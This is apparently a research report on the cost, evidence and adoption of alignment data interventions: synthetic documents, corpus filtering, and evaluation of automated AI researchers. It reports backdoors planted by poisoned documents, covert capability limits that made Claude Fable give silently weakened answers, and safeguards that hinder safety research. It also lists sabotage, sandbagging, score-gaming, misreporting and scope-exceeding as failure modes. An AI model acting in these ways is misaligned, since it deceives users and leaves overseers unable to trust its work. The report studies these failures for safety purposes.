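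Researchers at Google DeepMind, who trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its positive traits, found that first drafts of these documents were often unnatural. They had a model criticise each draft and ideally rewrite it from scratch. They advise developers on a budget to save their most expensive models for this stage, because even a bad draft followed by a critique can produce a better document than a single attempt by the same model.

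If a rewriting pass costs as much as writing the documents, two passes over 11 billion tokens would raise the total from $5,500 to $16,500. With a model that costs 20 times as much per token, a single pass would cost $110,000 for 11 billion tokens, or $3,400 for 340 million. Developers also discard documents that are unrealistic or too similar to each other, and discarding half would double the cost of each one they keep.

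Writing enough different documents could become a bigger problem than paying for them. A frontier developer that pretrained on 30 trillion tokens and wanted 1% of them to be synthetic would need 300 billion synthetic tokens, which would cost only $150,000 at the cheap rate. But Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 good documents for each of their 2,671 scenarios. To fill 300 billion tokens from the same scenarios, a developer would need around 150,000 documents for each, and most of them would presumably be variations on earlier ones.

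### Lost capability

Tice and colleagues describe the loss of capability from their method as minimal. Adding good examples lowered their post-trained models' average score on seven standard tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The individual results, shown in percent in the table, are less reassuring.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Good examples throughout | Good examples in midtraining only | Good examples in a final extra run |
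|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 53 | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 83 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 66 | 65 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| CUTE (spelling and letters) | 33 | 28 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
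| Average | 49 | 48 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

The model that saw good examples throughout lost 11 points on ARC Easy and 11 on PIQA. PIQA questions have two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%, and the model fell from 16 points above that to 5. The average fell less, partly because scores on factual recall and instruction-following hardly changed. The two models that saw the documents late lost 6 points on MMLU, although the researchers write that MMLU scores stayed largely consistent.

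It isn't clear that the documents caused these losses. The model that saw bad examples throughout did just as poorly on PIQA (54%), so the content of the examples can't be the whole explanation. The model trained on filtered text with good examples added throughout scored 84% on ARC Easy and 66% on PIQA, about as well as the unfiltered model, but only 24% on GSM8K. The losses seem to differ from run to run, as one might expect if much of the variation is chance.

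Tice and colleagues suggest two other causes. The creators of their web text had tuned it for good scores on tests including MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so adding almost anything might lower them. Adding documents throughout training also changed the order of the rest of the data. To separate these causes from chance, they would have had to train several copies of each model. Two more copies of the four main models would have cost about $280,000, compared with $32 to $350 for training on the documents.

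OpenAI's result is more encouraging. OpenAI trained its model on the documents without mixing in ordinary text, which should make forgetting more likely. After reasoning training, the model still did about as well on science and programming tests as the copy that wasn't trained on the documents. The reasoning training may have restored any abilities the model had lost, or larger models may lose less.

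Small losses in capability matter to a frontier developer because capability is so expensive. If the run described above needed 1% more training to make up for the loss caused by the documents, that would cost another $6 million, tens of thousands of times the cost of training on 340 million tokens of the documents. A developer will want to rule out even a small loss before it trains its main model on the documents, and that takes more runs and staff.

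### Staff time

The Google DeepMind researchers spent what they call "many FTE weeks" (weeks of full-time work) on midtraining without getting positive results, even though they were adapting published work, including the pipelines of Li and colleagues and of Kutasov and colleagues. They often saw severe capability losses.

Part of the trouble was the starting point. The team began with a version of Gemini that had already been through chat training, and suspects that training it on documents removed some of its basic chat skills. This also made the safety tests hard to interpret. In some of them, a well-behaved model refuses to use a software tool for a harmful action. A model that can no longer use the tool doesn't carry out the action either, and may even give a made-up reason for not doing so. The team thinks it helped to start again from a pretrained model and do the chat training afterwards.

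The documents needed work too. At first, the team generated them from a short list of traits, which forced the traits into situations where they didn't belong. If nearly every document shows a situation that calls for a trait and then shows the trait, the model can learn to display it all the time. The researchers saw an extreme case in their chat data, where examples of Gemini asking for clarification, each of which looked reasonable by itself, taught it to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

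Many of the documents also shared a plot in which someone criticises Gemini and then has an epiphany that Gemini was right. Others read like corporate publicity. To find such patterns, the team had a language model list what recurred in batches of the data, then count how often each pattern appeared in a larger sample. The documents that eventually worked came from a longer account of the traits, which explained how to weigh them against each other and when not to act on them. For each document, the team also planned which trait to show, how it would appear and why the action was an example of it.

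A developer who copies all of this should need less time than Google DeepMind did. But the team mostly didn't test its changes separately, so nobody knows which are worth the effort. The team also expects other language models to have different bad writing habits. And Gemini learned to list the desired traits before it reliably showed them in conversation, so a developer who checked only whether the model could list the traits would have declared success too early.

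The team doesn't say how many weeks it spent. If the failed attempts took 20 researcher-weeks at $10,000 each, they cost $200,000. Both numbers are guesses, and the second is probably low for a frontier developer. That total is more than 50 times the cost of writing 340 million tokens of documents, rewriting them with an expensive model and training on them. The staff could also have spent those weeks on other work. In this case, the chat fine-tuning worked without the documents, though adding them often helped further.

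A developer can presumably reuse much of a working pipeline for later models, so the labour is partly a one-off cost. For a developer building its first pipeline, data interventions will cost much more than the price of the tokens suggests.

### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues compared three times for adding good examples, and their results show how much a developer can save by adding them later. The short extra run after midtraining mixed synthetic documents with an equal amount of ordinary midtraining text. They describe this run as the last 1% of base-model training, though by token count it is closer to 0.2%. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions. The last column gives the results when the model is prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

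| When the model saw good examples | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Final extra run | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

After post-training, the model from the extra run was nearly as well aligned as the one that had seen good examples throughout (15.2% against 13.2%), though it had seen less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Oddly, spreading the same 500 million tokens over midtraining worked less well than the short extra run at the end. The documents may have more effect when they are concentrated, or the difference may be chance, since there was only one run of each kind. The researchers say that adding the documents during midtraining captures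 most of the benefit, which is true with the prompt, but without it the model got only about half of the improvement.

The extra run also takes far less compute to repeat. Trying a new set of documents throughout pretraining takes another 20,000 GPU-hours, or more than three days on the 256 processors that Tice and colleagues used. With a finished base model, the extra run takes about 36 GPU-hours, and post-training takes perhaps 175 more, judging by its length. So with the compute for one full run, a researcher could try nearly a hundred sets of documents and post-train the resulting model each time.

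Skipping the post-training to save more would be a mistake, because a base model's score is a poor guide to which version will work. Before post-training, the model from the extra run had by far the best score of the three, at 0.9%, and the model that saw good examples throughout had the worst. After post-training, the model that saw good examples throughout did better than the one from the extra run.

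Frontier developers have even more to gain from intervening late in training. On 100,000 H100s, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take nearly five months. A change to pretraining can reach users only after the developer has finished the next base model and post-trained it, and if the added documents turn out to be harmful, the developer can't remove them without retraining. A developer that already has a suitable base model could midtrain it on new documents this month. OpenAI says it studied midtraining because changes at that stage are easier to derisk than changes to pretraining, and so more likely to be adopted.

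Late insertion still leaves some delay. OpenAI had to run reinforcement learning to find out how its model would behave as an agent afterwards. If this stage now takes as much computing power as pretraining, as the estimate cited by the AI Futures Project suggests, a full test of one set of documents on a frontier model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers will instead test on smaller models or with shortened post-training and hope the result carries over.

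Adding documents late is cheaper, but frontier models may need early exposure, as the larger model in Minder and colleagues' study did on moral dilemmas. Developers would then have to pay for the slower method of adding them early. The evidence so far favours starting with late documents, because Tice and colleagues and Anthropic both got large effects from documents they added after pretraining.

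### Filtering the corpus

Filtering has different costs, because the developer has to check every document in the corpus, including the great majority that it will keep. The simplest method is to search for words. Tice and colleagues' blocklist removed, for example, any document that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". Searching for words takes hardly any computing power, but it is crude. The blocklist flagged a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on professional networking.

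More careful filtering needs a classifier, a model that classifies each document as one to keep or remove. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study that removed knowledge relevant to biological weapons, filtered in two stages to save computing power. It first cleared around 90% of more than 400 million documents by checking them against a list of about 6,000 terms, then ran a small classifier on the rest. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model. For a training run like that of Tice and colleagues, 1% is 200 GPU-hours, or $350.

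The classifier's compute as a percentage of training compute should fall as models grow, because classifying a document takes the same compute however large the trained model is. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) built a classifier from two small models, one that processes text forwards and one that processes it backwards. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training. Even if each of the two models has 224 million parameters, classifying a token takes about 0.3% as much compute as training a model with 50 billion active parameters on it.

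The cost rises quickly if the developer wants a more accurate classifier. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to find information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in Anthropic's training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on test documents, but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. Checking all the training data with a classifier as large as the model being trained would add a third to the cost of training, or about $200 million for the frontier run above.

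The expensive judge may not be worth using. A much smaller model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for the task was almost as accurate on the test documents. When they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check on real training data, the filter did worse, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons knowledge than one trained without filtering. The small classifier alone cut the model's above-chance accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge by about a third, without a significant loss on the other tests. But to show this, the researchers had to pretrain pairs of models from scratch, which surely cost far more than running the filter.

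Filters also throw away useful text. EleutherAI's list of terms, used without the classifier, removed about 10% of the training data, roughly as much as the blocklist of Tice and colleagues. Neither group saw much harm to general ability, but both had a large supply of web text from which to replace what they removed. A developer that has already used most of the good text available would find replacing it harder.

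Filtering individual tokens discards less useful text than filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to preserve related knowledge such as biology. Their document filter flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the text in those documents was medical. Hiding only the medical tokens, or not training the models to predict them, removed as much medical knowledge and did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology.

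Filtering is harder to leave until the end of training than adding documents is. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through training, it became about ten times less effective, measured by how much extra computing power the filtered model needed to match an unfiltered one on medical text. This makes sense for knowledge, since a model that has already learned medicine doesn't forget it just because it stops seeing medical text. They expect their results to extend to text that encourages misalignment, but they didn't test this. If they are right, every serious attempt at filtering requires waiting for a new base model to be trained.

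For alignment, filtering hardly seems worth the trouble. When Tice and colleagues combined it with good examples throughout, the base model made misaligned choices 4% of the time, versus 9% with good examples alone. After post-training, the combination did slightly better than good examples alone with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt and slightly worse without a prompt. They concluded that the gain didn't justify the complexity of filtering at scale or the risk of losing useful data.

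### What a filtered model would not know

A filter may remove the text that an automated alignment researcher needs. Tice and colleagues' blocklist removed any document that mentioned large language models, transformers (the design behind nearly all such models), reinforcement learning from human feedback, major AI companies or AI safety organisations. Technical terms from machine learning were among the most common reasons for removal. The remaining documents would include very little from the field in which the model was supposed to do research.

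None of the seven capability tests would reveal this. They cover school science, spelling and everyday physics, among other things, but barely touch on how AI systems are trained or how they fail. So we can learn almost nothing about the filtered model's value as a researcher from its average of 48%, only a point below the unfiltered model's. Its personality scores, which were closer to random guessing than those of the other models, are a hint of the problem. The researchers think it may have had a poor idea of how an AI system should behave.

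The team doesn't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. One of its main reasons is the worry that models would understand AI much less well, which would make them worse at alignment research and at advising policymakers about the risks. Filtering could also make training less safe. A model that has never read about reward hacking may still discover it during training, and would then be less able to recognise that its behaviour resulted from a fault in the training environment.

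A narrower filter that removed films about murderous robots but kept research papers would do less damage. But those papers contain some of the most detailed accounts of how a model might deceive its developers, and Chen and colleagues suggest removing the ones that describe effective strategies for deception, sabotage and reward hacking. Removing them might make a model less able to misbehave, but it would also remove much of what an automated researcher would need to catch another model using those strategies.

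The developer might instead filter the papers out of the training data and give them to the model when it needs them. In EleutherAI's tests, filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one on questions about biological research when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer. But research is much harder than looking up an answer, because the model has to notice that a result it only partly remembers is relevant to the problem.

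A developer could also train two versions. Rathi and Radford point out that a developer could put removed knowledge back into a filtered model fairly efficiently and give that version only to trusted users. For alignment research, the restored knowledge would include deception and oversight, so the developer would have to trust its research to a model that had learned about both, while the public used the filtered version.

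## Who can apply data interventions, and which developers do?

Only Anthropic and OpenAI can change the documents that Claude and ChatGPT, respectively, learn from. But organisations that don't pretrain frontier models can still use the method by adding documents late in training, which requires a base model and the means to post-train it. Several companies publish base models that anyone can download. Outsiders can use these to find out what works, and can write documents and tests that frontier developers might choose to adopt. Anthropic reports that it has used these methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, while the public evidence on OpenAI and Google DeepMind shows only experiments.

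### Changing a frontier model

Developers of closed models generally let customers fine-tune only the finished assistant, if they allow fine-tuning at all. The finished assistant is a poor starting point for a data intervention. Google DeepMind's researchers went back to an earlier version of Gemini, but outsiders can't do that with a closed model.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't always solve the problem. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models without base versions. When another researcher planned to train them on synthetic documents, Tice's co-author Kyle O'Brien asked whether it was a concern that the models had already been post-trained.

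Pretraining a frontier model from scratch is far beyond any outside group. Isambard-AI, the UK's most powerful public AI supercomputer, has 5,448 chips (University of Bristol, *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*), each containing an H100 processor. At the speed assumed for the cost estimates above, the whole machine would need more than seven years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

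A company that builds its product on an open base model is better placed because it can train the model on whatever documents it likes before making it an assistant. Any benefit will go only to its own customers, not to people who use the original model or someone else's version of it.

Late insertion also lets more people inside a frontier developer try the method. An interpretability team ran Google DeepMind's experiment, and the team could start from an existing checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) without asking anyone to alter a pretraining run.

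### Studying the method from outside

The controlled study by Tice and colleagues came largely from Geodesic Research, a small non-profit in Cambridge that Cameron Tice and Puria Radmard started in July 2025. When Geodesic asked for $450,000 on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already provided it with about $500,000 worth of H100 time for the first quarter of 2026. That would cover about 14 of the study's full training runs at the rental price Tice and colleagues assumed. Most of the money requested was for six months of salaries for three researchers, and the applicants wrote that "staffing, not compute, is our bottleneck."

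Tice and colleagues trained their models on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that cost £225 million and opened in July 2025. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* counts around 1,000 projects in the machine's first year. One of them, which builds language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, has used more than half a million GPU-hours, compared with the 20,000 that Tice and colleagues needed for each model.

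Other groups might still struggle to get the same deal. The machine serves research organisations in the UK, and every call for access has attracted more demand than it could meet. Geodesic is also unusually well connected. It lists advisers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, one of whom, Tomek Korbak, is first author on OpenAI's negative test. A researcher at AISI sponsors its work. Geodesic has since announced a larger grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, subject to final arrangements.

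Geodesic is now moving away from full pretraining. It mostly uses Nemotron 3 Super, an open Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters (12 billion active), which it considers about as capable as o4-mini. An outside group can therefore work at roughly the capability level of OpenAI's experiment. That level is well behind the frontier but far above that of the models in the original study.

O'Brien reports that Nemotron acts on what it learns from synthetic documents and keeps the same capabilities as a copy that never saw them. Young describes a project in which the documents described AIs as aligned except in a special quarantine mode, marked by a new token, where they can be misaligned. The aim was to confine any bad behaviour the model picked up in later training to that mode, which developers could then avoid using. The project's paper reports that the misalignment did generalise selectively.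 Before publication, O'Brien called the results of this line of work modestly positive and the approach not yet ready for production.

The group's main plan, which is more ambitious, is to reproduce the midtraining and early fine-tuning that a developer might use, then put the model through reinforcement learning on agentic tasks that could teach it bad habits. Showing that a good starting point makes the model less likely to learn those habits, or to carry them into new situations, would fill the most important gap in the evidence.

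### What an open model does not supply

Researchers who download a base model usually don't get its training data. This matters because training only on new documents can make a model forget old skills. The standard precaution is to mix in "replay" data, meaning text the model has already seen. O'Brien says that safety researchers often omit it and then struggle with incoherent models. If the training data is secret, researchers can only approximate it, though public web text is a reasonable guess. Replay is easier with models from Ai2, the non-profit institute behind OLMo, because Ai2 publishes the data.

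Outsiders also lack detailed training recipes. Geodesic complains that Kutasov and colleagues describe their work in too little detail to replicate. Kutasov and colleagues partly concede this, warning that undocumented details of Anthropic's training may matter and that another company's base models may respond differently. If a replication failed, it would therefore be hard to tell whether the method was fragile or the outsiders had missed a step.

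Reinforcement learning may be the hardest part of a developer's training for outsiders to reproduce. If documents lose their effect during months of training on a developer's private tasks, experiments on an open model trained on public tasks might not detect it. Outsiders can build a demanding substitute, as Geodesic intends, but only the developer can check how closely it resembles its own training.

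One remedy would be to give some outsiders limited access. *Let's have more partial insiders* argues that much valuable work comes from people who have some of a lab employee's access without being employees. This access can include model checkpoints, pretraining data, reward models and reinforcement learning environments. For this research, a recent base checkpoint and a realistic set of environments would be more useful than access to the finished model. Developers would want security assurances in return. O'Brien has wondered whether groups like his should obtain a formal security certification, and whether a contract with a European data centre would count against them.

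### When the research assistant is restricted

Outside researchers also depend on commercial models to write code and run experiments, and the developers of those models can restrict that help. Anthropic did so in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable would give deliberately weakened answers to requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's documentation, where the first example of such a request is "building pretraining pipelines". The same essay points out that much of technical safety research is hard to separate from frontier development.

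Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of Fable's traffic, but they could affect a large share of a pretraining researcher's requests. Silent limits are also worse for research than refusals, because if a training run went badly, the researcher couldn't tell whether the idea was poor or Fable had supplied weakened code.

Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy the day after the release. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic now openly routes requests for help with frontier training to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

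O'Brien has run into the revised limits in his own safety work. Fable helps him launch and monitor training runs, but its safeguards flag attempts to speed up the infrastructure, particularly analysis of detailed records of how the processors spend their time. He doesn't yet know how much he loses by using Opus for those tasks. His team hasn't tried open models because it has built many of its tools around Claude and finds the safeguards less trouble than switching.

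So the guardrails seem to be a nuisance for now. Goldman quotes a broader objection from Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, that Anthropic uses its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Anthropic defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping the actors most willing to break its terms. But if AI systems come to do most pretraining research, a restriction like this could disadvantage outsiders much more than a shortage of processors does.

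### Supplying documents and tests

Outsiders can also influence a frontier developer by releasing work it can use. Tice and colleagues published their models, data and evaluations in January 2026, and OpenAI's test followed in March. The test produced evidence on reasoning training that Tice and colleagues could not have afforded to collect. But they had no control over how OpenAI used the documents, and the model OpenAI tested was an experiment rather than a product.

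Hyperstition AI also tried to reach models through the public internet. (A hyperstition is a fiction that helps make itself true.) In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, its founder, Aaron Silverbook, guessed that training sets contain about a billion words of fiction about AI, 700 million of them in stories where AI misbehaves. He calculated that doubling the fiction in which AI behaves well would cost about $7,000, at a few dollars for each machine-written book of 100,000 words. He received $5,000 from ACX Grants.

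The first result was a set of 5,000 novels that retell old plots with a friendly AI. They appear to be the source of the *Huckleberry Finn* retelling that had little effect in the tests by Tice and colleagues. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Silverbook reports that some people at AI labs were also experimenting with the novels.

He then generated 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression, about a benevolent being that never stops helping humanity. Each story illustrates three principles from Claude's constitution. The plan was to train a model on the stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings, so that it might bypass what it had learned about AIs. The models that wrote the stories sometimes had trouble illustrating the principles. For instance, a story about minimising existential risk seemed to need a villain like "Doctor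 Apocalypse".

Geodesic tested the stories, and Silverbook calls the results mildly positive in *Special Persona Training*. Repetitive text that simply asserted that the beings are always good seemed to work better. He has become more pessimistic about using fiction to give an AI a character, and suspects that his stories are too repetitive for human readers but not repetitive enough to train a model well. He also worries that telling a deployed model it is an angel could confuse it.

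Hyperstition's public dataset gave researchers something to test for very little money, but it probably won't achieve much as an attempt to change the internet. Silverbook himself wrote that "any alignment strategy which hinges on the internet being nice is already doomed". If a frontier developer included all of the dataset's roughly one billion tokens in a corpus of 30 trillion, they would make up about 0.003% of it, compared with the 1% that Tice and colleagues used. The developer's filters for quality and duplication might remove them first.

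A small number of documents can sometimes have a large effect. The University of Bristol describes another study on Isambard-AI, by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, in which about 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor in models of widely different sizes. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. But the trigger can be something that hardly appears in other text, so little in the training data contradicts the backdoor, whereas stories about good AIs have to compete with everything else people write about AI.

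Future models will also train on ordinary writing about AI failures unless developers filter it out. O'Brien's example is the detailed post-mortems of the July 2026 attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. He is unsure how much these could help a misaligned model. He and his co-authors don't ask people to censor themselves, though some critics online thought they did. Developers can add good examples to the training data or remove selected text from it without asking the public to stop discussing AI failures.

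### Which developers have adopted the method

Anthropic is the clearest case of production use. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic applied the techniques in their study to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. They list the three parts of Claude's alignment training: training on documents about the constitution, high-quality chat examples, and varied reinforcement learning environments. They also say their findings account for most of the changes to Claude's alignment data between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

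They describe a routine for getting such changes into a product. Researchers hypothesise what causes a bad behaviour, test the hypothesis, and look for a remedy that also improves results on an evaluation unlike the training data. They then apply the remedy to a large training run and check for the expected improvement and any unexpected side effects.

This evidence is first-hand, but it is a company's account of its own work. Kutasov and colleagues don't say how many documents went into any released model. The training they describe starts from a base model, so it is midtraining as this report uses the term. They don't show that Anthropic changes the web text Claude is first trained on, though other Anthropic researchers have experimented with filtering out information about weapons.

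OpenAI has advertised a research job in this area and published an experiment, but neither shows that data interventions have changed its products. The advertisement, *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*, describes a team whose aims include "safer priors through targeted pretraining and mid-training interventions", detecting unsafe behaviour early in training, and designing models that are easier to control. OpenAI evidently takes the idea seriously, since it offers a salary of $295,000 to $445,000. The experiment was on a separate model, and its results were too weak to justify using the experiment's documents in a released one.

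Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained a version of Gemini 3 Flash on documents about the model's good traits. The team published the experiment as an informal research update and did not claim that the released model had the same training. Gemini 3 Flash is a commercial model, so the experiment is closer to production than most. But the chat examples alone worked well, which gives Google less reason to add a midtraining stage that caused the team so much trouble.

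The only clue about Microsoft is indirect. O'Brien, who used to work there, says the company trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model with very little AI-generated text and without distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A developer with that approach would have to make an exception for millions of synthetic documents. O'Brien's impression is that Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra relies heavily on both AI-generated text and distillation, so a few hundred million more synthetic tokens would not be unusual there. Neither observation shows whether either company has used documents about AI behaviour.

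It is hard to say whether Ai2's midtraining counts as an alignment intervention. According to O'Brien, much of OLMo's midtraining data resembles the conversations and worked reasoning used later in fine-tuning, and Nathan Lambert, who led OLMo's post-training, told him that the line between the two stages is blurring. OLMo may therefore learn during midtraining how an assistant behaves, whether or not anyone at Ai2 intended this as an alignment measure. This might partly explain why OLMo 2 did as well on Tice and colleagues' questions as the model they had trained on good examples.

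If a developer such as Meta, xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek says nothing about the method, that is also little evidence about whether the developer uses it. In May 2026, Anthropic published its detailed account of how it made Opus 4.5, more than five months after releasing the model.

### Why a developer might adopt it, or wait

A developer that already midtrains its models on synthetic text can apply the method with little extra work, by adding another set of documents. It does not need to invent a new training algorithm, and the finished model runs no slower. OpenAI also says in its advertisement that better priors could make later alignment training more efficient.

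Developers also have commercial reasons to want well-behaved agents. Young describes, without endorsing, an argument that poor alignment is becoming a bottleneck for useful AI, so fixing it would speed up the development of more capable systems. Some people conclude from this that much alignment research does harm. But if poor alignment is a bottleneck, even a developer that isn't especially public-spirited has a reason to adopt a method that works.

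The main reason to wait is uncertainty about whether data interventions work well enough. Results from Anthropic and OpenAI support different conclusions, and neither set has been replicated much. A developer would also risk an expensive training run, and documents that help one base model may not help the next. OpenAI also raises the possibility that making misalignment more salient to a model could make the model harder to monitor. A safety team that relies on reading a model's reasoning would want to rule that out before using these interventions.

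The same caution explains why developers prefer to intervene late. OpenAI tested midtraining for this reason, and frontier labs told Geodesic that midtraining would be easier for them to integrate than pretraining. Geodesic therefore looks for simple methods that it can test and hand over. In its funding application, Geodesic said it might fail because its results don't hold up in larger models and more realistic tests, or because developers never use them.

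Secrecy slows adoption. Developers treat the composition of their training data as a competitive advantage, and describing it can expose them to copyright claims. A company that finds a good mixture of documents therefore has reasons to keep it private, and its rivals may repeat its failures.

### What developers have to disclose

Existing laws partly cover these choices but don't require developers to explain them clearly to the public. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, main design choices and data curation, and to give this documentation to regulators on request. The documentation ought to cover data interventions, but it isn't public. The Act also requires a public summary of the training content, which mainly describes where the data came from.

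California's AB 2013, a 2024 law on training-data transparency, comes somewhat closer. It requires developers to publish whether they cleaned or modified their datasets, and for what purpose. They must also state whether they used synthetic data, but they don't have to explain why. A developer would have to give a reason for filtering out stories about murderous robots, but could add millions of synthetic stories about honest ones and report only that it used synthetic data. The law therefore requires more disclosure about filtering, even though filtering improved alignment less than adding synthetic data did in the experiments.

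Frontier developers' published safety frameworks mostly cover dangerous capabilities and safeguards against them. A developer could probably follow its framework without describing any of the documents it used to improve a model's character.

System cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, would be a natural place for this information. Anthropic disclosed Fable's silent limits in one paragraph of a 319-page card, and outside researchers objected within hours. In a paragraph of the same length, developers could report how many alignment documents they trained a model on, at what stage of training, and how the model compared with a copy trained without them.

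## What would make an early automated researcher trustworthy?

Whether data interventions are worth the effort depends partly on what can go wrong when a developer relies on an automated researcher, an AI system that carries out research tasks with little human help. Early automated researchers still work under human direction and are much better at running experiments than at judging what the results mean.

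### What automated researchers do now

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But people still set priorities, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI made these measurements itself and used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded.

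Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, in the same month. The company estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The experiment closest to automated alignment research also comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten alignment failures, such as deception and caving to a user's mistaken beliefs, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score.

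A method's result on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, or (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline). The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left any benchmark at its starting level scored zero overall. For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

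The comparison with humans favours the agents because the 28 human researchers had to submit ideas without seeing how they scored, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. The check for lost capability would also reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 points or more in five. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour to run and found methods that worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

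Agents have done much worse on research that has no score to maximise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review its answers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and rented processors. It debugged the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, but the reviewers gave them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when the researchers repeated one of the projects with it.

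The study was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. But the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either. Opus 4.8 did well in Anthropic's experiment, where it could use benchmarks to check whether an idea had worked, but badly here, where it had to judge that for itself.

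### Five ways to fail

An automated researcher could deliberately betray its developers' trust, or it could do bad work that nobody notices. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) treats the first problem, scheming, separately from the second, failures to evaluate the work. Dividing these problems further is useful because different failures seem to come from different parts of training.

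| Failure | Suspected cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging safety work or withholding effort | Expectations learned from text, gaps in safety training | Weak, and mostly from staged tests |
| Gaming the score | Reward errors in reinforcement learning | Fairly strong, but mostly from developers |
| Overstating or misreporting results | Reward errors, sometimes lack of skill | Moderate, since the two are hard to separate |
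| Exceeding authorised scope | Rewards for persistence, gaps in safety training | Moderate, and largely from one incident |
| Honest but poor judgement that reviewers miss | Lack of skill | Moderate, though researchers dispute which skill |

Sabotage would be the hardest failure to recover from, because a capable saboteur would try to make its work look sound. Evidence of sabotage comes mainly from tests designed to provoke it, such as Anthropic's research-sabotage scenario. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) also cites a 2025 Anthropic study, *Automated researchers can subtly sandbag*, in which the experimenters told Claude models to do poor research on purpose. That study tested what models can do when instructed, so it doesn't show whether they would choose to sabotage research.

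The evidence that pretraining text and gaps in safety training are to blame comes largely from Claude 4. The model apparently fell back on its alignment prior when it used tools, but nobody has traced that behaviour to particular documents.

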